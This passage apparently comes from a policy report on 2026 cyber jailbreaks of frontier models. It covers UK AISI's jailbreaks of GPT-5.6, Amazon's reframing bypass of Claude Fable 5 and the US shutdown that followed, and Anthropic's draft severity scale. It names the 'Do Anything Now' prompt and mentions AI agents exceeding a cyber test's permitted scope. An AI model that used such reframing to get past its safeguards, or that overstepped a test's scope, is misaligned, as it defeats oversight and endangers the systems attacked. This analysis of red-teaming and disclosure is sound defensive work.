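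UK AISI also reported universal cyber jailbreaks of the GPT-5.6 family, whose flagship model is Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the testers found them in every round, often within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its full skill on public hacking tests. By the launch on 9 July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

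This partly answers AI Lab Watch's question about how hard it is to find new flaws. It was not very hard for testers with inside access to the cyber safeguards.

OpenAI had also run an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the early safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further repairs it succeeded on none. That last result covers only this one known jailbreak, and UK AISI kept finding others.

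Cyber misuse may be harder to block than biological misuse, because someone fixing a system often needs the same help as someone breaking into it. GPT-5.6's monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological material in OpenAI's difficult test cases, but only 80.6% of the cyber material. The two sets of cases differ, so the comparison is rough. OpenAI's safeguards for Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models, and OpenAI admitted that this would inconvenience some legitimate users.

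OpenAI justified releasing the model by arguing that serious harm takes many successful steps and that its monitoring and bans give it several chances to stop an attacker. This argument is reasonable for attackers who have to discover a jailbreak by trial and error, but weaker for those who are given a working one, since they skip the stage that sets off the most alarms. The US government was stricter with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which it restricted in June over a cyber jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

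Eight weeks after the GPT-5.6 launch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained with new methods to resist jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company also retested earlier jailbreaks, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). These should include UK AISI's. The old cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. OpenAI still found new jailbreaks that obtained help with exploits, and it added mitigations for those too. OpenAI could therefore respond to individual jailbreaks before launching GPT-5.6, but the better-trained model came with the next release.

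### Who publishes the results and who gets access

When the two companies described this work in 2025, neither institute published its own findings. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) both refer readers to the companies' posts for details. Even UK AISI's favourable verdict on OpenAI's biological safeguards appeared in OpenAI's post. It is reasonable for the developers to withhold working attacks, but they should not be the only source on whether a fix worked.

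OpenAI has nonetheless published some embarrassing results, including the six-hour jailbreak, the failed check of GPT-5.5 and UK AISI's warning about GPT-5.6. This makes its accounts more credible, though outsiders can't know what it left out. The institutes could publicly state whether they had retested each fix and whether it worked, without describing any attack.

Few outsiders can have this much access, because criminals could use a model without safeguards or a list of known weaknesses. Testing hacking ability also carries risks. In August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that AI agents had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber test. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. Staff and money are also limited. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes CAISI as a severely underfunded $15 million pilot programme.

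OpenAI also gave four private organisations similar access to GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June, and says it mitigated everything they found before launch. Four such organisations also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI chose organisations it had worked with for a long time, which reduces the training needed but makes it hard for newcomers to take part.

Ines would probably not qualify, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's engineers could still use the same tools on her report. They already have the classifier scores, the monitors' reasoning and the unprotected models, so they can run her prompts and see which layer failed without showing her anything secret.

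## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak report and the model's withdrawal, June 2026

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had just released. Amazon told Anthropic, as coordinated disclosure requires, but Amazon's chief executive also told the US government. The next day the government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the United States had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use.

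Anthropic had released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model. Anthropic considered that model better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than every other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair flaws in their own software.

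The main events below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By 11 June | Amazon's researchers find the jailbreak, and Amazon tells Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells White House officials and the Treasury Secretary |
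| 12 June, just after 5 p.m. | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both models |
| 12 June, by 10 p.m. | Anthropic takes both models offline for all users |
| 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington to meet officials |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
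| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

### Who told the government

Herrera and Nolan give the most detailed account of the warning, citing two sources familiar with Amazon. Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

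Other reports make the contact look less accidental. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials that night to share its findings, and at least five other companies also called them that evening or the next morning. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

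The administration denies that Amazon's call caused the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials may therefore have been ready to act when Jassy called.

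Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government, which is the usual order. But Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic had almost no time to respond. Jassy may not have expected the government to go as far as a ban, since Amazon had a lot to lose from one. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire.

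### Friday's ultimatum

The two sides disagree about what happened next. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. An official told Axios that the administration had spoken with Anthropic for hours early that day, trying to get it to pull the model.

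Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 online. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Nolan, Amodei argued in his calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the report.

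Anthropic could not have retrained a classifier in 90 minutes. A quick filter rule would have been a poor substitute, because the requests in Amazon's report resembled ordinary programming work. Anthropic might have sent all code-repair requests to an older model for a few days, but it is unclear whether anyone proposed this.

The Commerce Department's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

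According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern, and the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had to guess that Amazon's report was the reason. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

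### What the jailbreak produced

Anthropic showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty pioneer who has criticised NDAs for finders. She runs the security company Luta Security and believes she was the only outside expert to have read the paper. According to her account in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the fixes.

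Moussouris denies that this was a jailbreak, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) quotes her calling it "Defense Oriented Prompting". She is right that this is routine work for defenders, but Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same task when it was described differently. That is a bypass in the ordinary sense, even if it was harmless, and Anthropic calls it one.

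Some caution is warranted because Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reader. But she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and she co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed with her in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Their support is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, since Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the paper.

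### The same tasks on weaker models

Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government. It also gave weaker models the tasks that Fable 5 had performed. This is a useful triage test for any jailbreak, because a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new if the attacker can get the same answer from an older model.

| Task in Amazon's report | Weaker models that could do it |
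|---|---|
| Find the vulnerabilities | Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them | Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, three versions of Opus, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

The exploit code result is especially striking because Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, so a US export order would not have kept it from anyone. Anthropic had already said on 12 June that other public models could find these vulnerabilities without any bypass.

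The test's tasks were easy enough that weak and strong models all succeeded, so the comparison can't show what a strong model would do with harder code. Officials presumably feared that the same technique would get Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find. To rule that out, Anthropic would have had to apply the technique to code whose flaws weaker models miss. The company states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

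This gap matters more if Moussouris is right that nobody can remove the ability Amazon's researchers used without making the model worse at fixing bugs. A model that is unusually good at fixing code would then also reveal unusually obscure flaws to anyone who asks for a repair. That wouldn't have justified the order by itself, but it is a better reason for concern than the simple flaws in Amazon's paper.

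### The safety margin

Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only what it calls the safety margin, the requests its classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic includes this margin because many cybersecurity requests could be either harmful or harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers will usually get help with requests in this margin, not with the dangerous ones beyond it.

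In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, breaking into systems as a test, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
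| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, installing patches | Allow, though the margin causes some wrongful blocks |

The reported technique mostly fits Anthropic's conclusion. Repairing known flaws is benign on this list, and finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk. The code that demonstrated an exploit is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation, so on a literal reading that one result went beyond the margin.

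Anthropic would probably answer that the code gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from Haiku. The code may also have been one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes. Defenders often test a fix by trying the attack again, so the same script can serve a defender or an attacker. Either explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic said in its first statement only that the technique had identified some minor vulnerabilities, and did not disclose the exploit code until 30 June.

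A wide margin blocks many more harmless requests than harmful ones because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million programming requests are harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of the others. It will block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. If a wider margin caught the last harmful request but doubled the rate at which harmless requests were blocked, it would block another 9,999 of them.

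Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model and expected it to frustrate users. It thought the larger margin was worthwhile because it could then offer the model's other abilities to everyone. Many users had already complained that the safeguards were too broad when Amazon's researchers found a gap in them.

### A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts

Anthropic considered the finding minor, but it worked closely with the government on an improved classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It finished training the classifier within three weeks of the model's release. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

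The new classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. At first sight this seems not very reassuring, because an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If the chance per attempt were 0.5%, which is also consistent with "over 99%", the attacker would still have a 39% chance.

These figures overstate the danger. Repeated attempts are unlikely to be independent, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. More importantly, an attacker who succeeds gains very little. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help with an attack. For the tasks in Amazon's report, asking a weaker model once would be easier than asking Fable 5 a hundred times.

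The same 1% would be alarming for a jailbreak that unlocked help no other model could give. The figure also covers only the technique in the report, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts or variations it tested.

The use of Opus 4.8 as a fallback makes the value of the repair even less obvious. Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in Amazon's test, so someone who repeats the test and gets blocked is passed to a model that can do the same work, though it has its own safeguards. The repair can make a real difference only with harder code, where Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.8. But honest programmers also lose the most on that code when Fable 5 blocks their requests.

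Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replies that this is the work defenders do every day. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they must accept the weaker model when the classifier blocks them. She also expects other US developers to make their safeguards too sensitive to avoid similar treatment.

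CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. The public knows of this assessment through the developer, as it does of UK AISI's favourable verdict on OpenAI in 2025. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, it is awkward for the administration. When the House committee asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models, but CAISI apparently thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the department restricted it.

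### Was the order justified?

The administration had some good reasons to worry. Only Fable 5's safeguards separated the public from a model with Mythos's abilities, and outsiders had found a way past one of them within two days. Nobody in government could know immediately how widely the technique worked. An official also told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This partly answers Anthropic's objection that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new models.

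Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic for other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite the Washington Post's report that the company gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, got the list approved, and later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

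Anthropic had prepared for jailbreaks and said openly that people would find some. It doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch. The US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government had not objected.

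The two sides were already feuding, which makes it harder to accept that the order was purely about safety. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on ruling out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance instead of allowing any lawful use of its models. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with this dispute. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

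On the published evidence, the order was an overreaction. A pause of a few days could have been sensible to let Anthropic and CAISI work out how far the technique reached, and the weaker-model test would have quickly given them a partial answer. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", which doesn't fit a demonstration that Haiku could reproduce. The government may have had other evidence, perhaps about the suspected Chinese group, but it has not shown any.

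The order may also discourage people from reporting flaws. Ma reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. People who find flaws also have a reason to hesitate. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues joked about their company having "snitched" on Anthropic, while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5.

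### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. This letter covered every foreign national in the world, whereas the earlier ones concerned specific buyers.

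Export law clearly applies to some transfers of software and technical information, but a person who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, while the weights stay on the servers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's authority plausible on its face. He argued that controls on the weights would fit the law best but would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic. The government could also treat some answers as controlled technology, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items such as hacking software.

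A ban on all foreign use is harder to defend. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. The House passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the rules treat this as an export to that person's country. But in 2016 the department explained that potential access alone isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights or the code.

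The department could reply that a competitor can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. The essay responds that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules don't count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay also points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality.

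Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later.

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It set up a voluntary framework in which developers can show the government powerful models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, and it says that nothing in the section on these models authorises mandatory licensing. That wording leaves the Commerce Department's powers under other laws in place, so the letter did not directly contradict it. But companies now have good reason to treat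 the framework as compulsory. Kessler told the committee that they know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it, and the Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing.

### What Anthropic promised the government

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in return for three commitments from Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Its letter included no criteria for doing so and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

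Anthropic said in its own post that when a model advances the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers earlier access to the model and its safeguards, with staff to help them. It will also set aside computing power for the government's tests and research. When it learns of a significant jailbreak, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. A researcher who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic should therefore expect officials to hear about it, and the government should be less likely to learn of the next one from a competitor or an investor.

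Anthropic also promised to take part in a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the executive order of 2 June had directed the Treasury to form with the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning for flaws, confirms them, and decides which repairs are most urgent. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes how it works within CISA's existing platform for coordinating vulnerability reports. Participation is voluntary.

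The clearinghouse handles flaws that AI models find in software, not flaws in the models themselves. If someone used a jailbroken Fable 5 to find a hole in a bank's software, the clearinghouse would handle the hole, but the executive order makes no similar provision for the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers used vulnerabilities they already knew about, but a report of a more serious jailbreak might include new ones. The developer would then have to warn the software's makers as well as repair its own safeguards.

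Laws also require developers to report some safety problems, but these duties do not normally cover a flaw that has caused no harm, and none of those described here would have covered Amazon's report. The code of practice for the EU AI Act commits developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure, within two to fifteen days depending on the harm. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of its categories require actual harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but a jailbreak by an outsider does not fit that description. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the most likely to apply before anyone has suffered damage, because manufacturers must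 send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. But this duty began only in September 2026, excludes many purely hosted services, and is not triggered by a researcher's test.

### A channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic also opened a public programme for reporting jailbreaks that produce help with hacking. Security researchers can submit potential jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive and manage flaw reports. Submissions are unpaid and don't require an NDA. Anthropic promised that a team would watch the most important reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks, it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

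Before this, outsiders who found a cyber jailbreak had a less specialised way to report it. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks people to e-mail it jailbreaks and other safety concerns, with enough detail to reproduce them. Its bounty programme for conventional security flaws, also on HackerOne, pays only for reports with reproducible steps.

The lack of payment is a weakness, since professional jailbreak researchers may prefer to work on Anthropic's paid bounty for biological weapons jailbreaks. But with a safety margin this wide, many people could get a harmless answer that the classifier should have blocked. If Anthropic paid for each one, it would spend a lot of money and staff time on findings like Amazon's. It could avoid this by paying only for jailbreaks that give attackers something weaker models can't, using the comparison it ran in June.

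Separately from Amazon's report, an AI researcher publicly posted what appeared to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model to continue after it had refused in conversation. The separate classifiers were still working, so in Anthropic's view the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the safety systems. A finder may reasonably count any answer the model first refused to give as a success. To settle such disagreements more consistently, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

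## Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

When Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was, they had no common scale for comparing their judgements. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4.

Developers need such a scale even when no government is involved, because there will always be more jailbreaks to fix. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. A developer therefore has to decide which reports to handle first, and finders and governments need some way to check that decision.

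The word "universal" is too vague to show how serious a jailbreak is. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties, a universal jailbreak only has to work on a short list of questions about one kind of danger. The think tank CNAS (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if the same text, added to many different requests, gets forbidden answers, possibly in unrelated fields. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a prompt that worked with almost any request to the first version of ChatGPT. Few jailbreaks have been broader, but that model could have given an expert hacker very little help.

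### What CVSS measures and leaves out

Software security has a common scale for severity, CVSS. When Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database scored EchoLeak differently, anyone could see which fields they disagreed on. Jailbreaks have no common scale, so a finder and a developer who disagree about how serious one is can't compare their scores in this way.

Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, is a good example of how CVSS works. An attacker could run code on a server by getting it to record a specially written message. Oracle described the flaw as easy to exploit over a network without logging in. CVSS turns each such fact into a number and multiplies the numbers to measure how easy the attack is:

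exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

The other part of the score measures harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Log4Shell could do serious harm to all three, which gives an impact score of about 6.0. The formula adds the two parts and multiplies the total by 1.08 because the flaw also endangers systems beyond the vulnerable component. The result is about 10.7, but CVSS caps scores at 10, which is the score Rapid7 lists.

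If a flaw harms none of the three, its CVSS score is 0, however easy the attack is. Ines's jailbreak would score 0 for the same reason it wouldn't qualify for a CVE. CVSS measures harm to computer systems and the data in them, but the victims of Ines's jailbreak would be people whom someone poisoned.

CVSS also has a weakness that a jailbreak scale could easily repeat. Its basic score measures how bad a flaw could be, but not whether attackers are using it. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied* notes that the official record for Log4Shell leaves users to add how mature the available exploits are. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, companies that use EPSS can cover the same risk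 with an eighth of the repair work. CISA has stopped basing its repair requirements for federal agencies on CVSS.

### The four axes

Anthropic outlined its scale on 30 June, in an announcement that Resilient Cyber quotes, and published a fuller draft a few days later. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes: capability gain and breadth, which describe what an attacker gets, and ease of weaponization and discoverability, which describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

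| Axis | Question | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | 0: no further | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different ones |
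| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | 0: it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

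Capability gain matters most because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated "Informational", or CJS-0, however broad or widely known it is. Anthropic compares the jailbroken model with what attackers can already use, including vulnerability scanners, public exploit kits and weaker AI models. Poor answers reduce the gain. For example, if a jailbroken model lists ten supposed vulnerabilities and only one is real, an attacker still needs an expert's judgement to pick it out.

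Anthropic separates skill at hacking from skill at prompting. A jailbreak that gives professional hackers much better tools scores high on capability gain, but it scores low on ease of weaponization if only a specialist in language models can get it to work.

Anthropic says this axis measures human effort, but in the June outline, needing many retries is a reason for a low score. A jailbreak like Ines's, which works about once in twenty tries, needs many retries but little human effort, because a script can make them.

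Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level: None (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many hacking tasks is CJS-4. A database attack taken from common tutorials is CJS-0.

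The calculated level is a minimum, which staff can raise but not lower. Anthropic suggests raising it if:

- one of the outputs is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software
- the developer has no way to mitigate the jailbreak soon
- the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other unfixed findings.

This rule sensibly guards against a company's temptation to understate severity, but it applies only after someone has assigned the points, so a company that wants a lower level can still award fewer points.

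### Two worked examples

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to explain why a jailbreak's level can change. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw, first in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, and then today, when every scanner can. Amazon's Fable 5 finding can be scored the same way. The points in this table are illustrative and don't come from Anthropic. They assume that all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, so the maximum total is 16.

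| Case | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell in 2021, difficult technique kept secret | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Log4Shell in 2021, simple technique posted online | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Log4Shell today | 0 | – | – | – | Scoring stops (CJS-0) |
| Amazon's finding, on Anthropic's evidence | 0 | – | – | – | Scoring stops (CJS-0) |
| Amazon's finding, on a critic's assumptions, technique treated as secret | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
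| Amazon's finding, on a critic's assumptions, technique treated as easy to find | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

In the 2021 case, the jailbreak scores 0 for breadth if it finds only Log4Shell. Its total of 4 looks much too low for an unknown flaw that could let attackers into servers around the world. Anthropic lets staff raise the level in cases like this, where a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

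Today the jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain, although the model does the same thing as before. Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10 because an unpatched server is as vulnerable as ever. The scores differ because CVSS measures how dangerous the flaw is, while the CJS measures how much a model that can find the flaw helps an attacker.

The Amazon case is harder to score. Based on Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same tasks, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, so it is CJS-0.

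A critic could assume the technique would also work on harder code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that weaker models miss. The critic might then give it 3 points for capability gain. Breadth could score 2, since the technique would reveal many kinds of flaw but help with only part of an attack. Ease could also score 2, because the prompts were simple but Amazon's researchers had to do several steps by hand.

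Discoverability could score anywhere from 0 to 4. Amazon's researchers found the technique within two days of the release, and other people could easily think of asking a model to fix code instead of reviewing it. But Amazon reported it privately, and Anthropic gives 0 to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. That rule in the draft needs changing, because a finder's silence doesn't stop other people from having the same idea. If officials were right to suspect that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, a score of 0 would be wrong.

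Katie Moussouris says that blocking this ability makes the model worse at repairing code. If she is right, then on the critic's assumptions the developer would have no quick way to mitigate the jailbreak, so staff would also have a reason to raise the level.

With the scale, both sides in the June dispute would have known that the level depended mainly on the capability gain with harder code, though the scale alone would not have settled the dispute.

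### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal and other scales

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) likens the system to CVSS and reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the CJS axes. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google worked on the CJS and all belong to the Forum, so the proposal probably developed from the CJS draft.

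The Frontier Model Forum is well placed to host a common severity scale. Its members already exchange collections of jailbreaks and information about vulnerabilities, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that each member has also published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Under these frameworks, a developer adds safeguards once a model's abilities pass a threshold. A severity scale could help the developer judge how much of that protection a jailbreak removes.

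Other organisations have their own scales. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which also covers problems such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber favours moving the jailbreak scale to OWASP or a similar body, and warns that practitioners will have to translate between incompatible scales if every company keeps its own. Its author acknowledges being biased as a founding member of AIVSS. The founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so a merger of the two scales is possible.

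0DIN, which runs a bounty for jailbreaks, already scores them from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score depends on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how well it works across subjects, and how dangerous the answers are. The CJS has no axis for the number of companies affected, so two jailbreaks could get the same level even if one worked only on Fable 5 and the other on every leading model.

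### Who assigns the points

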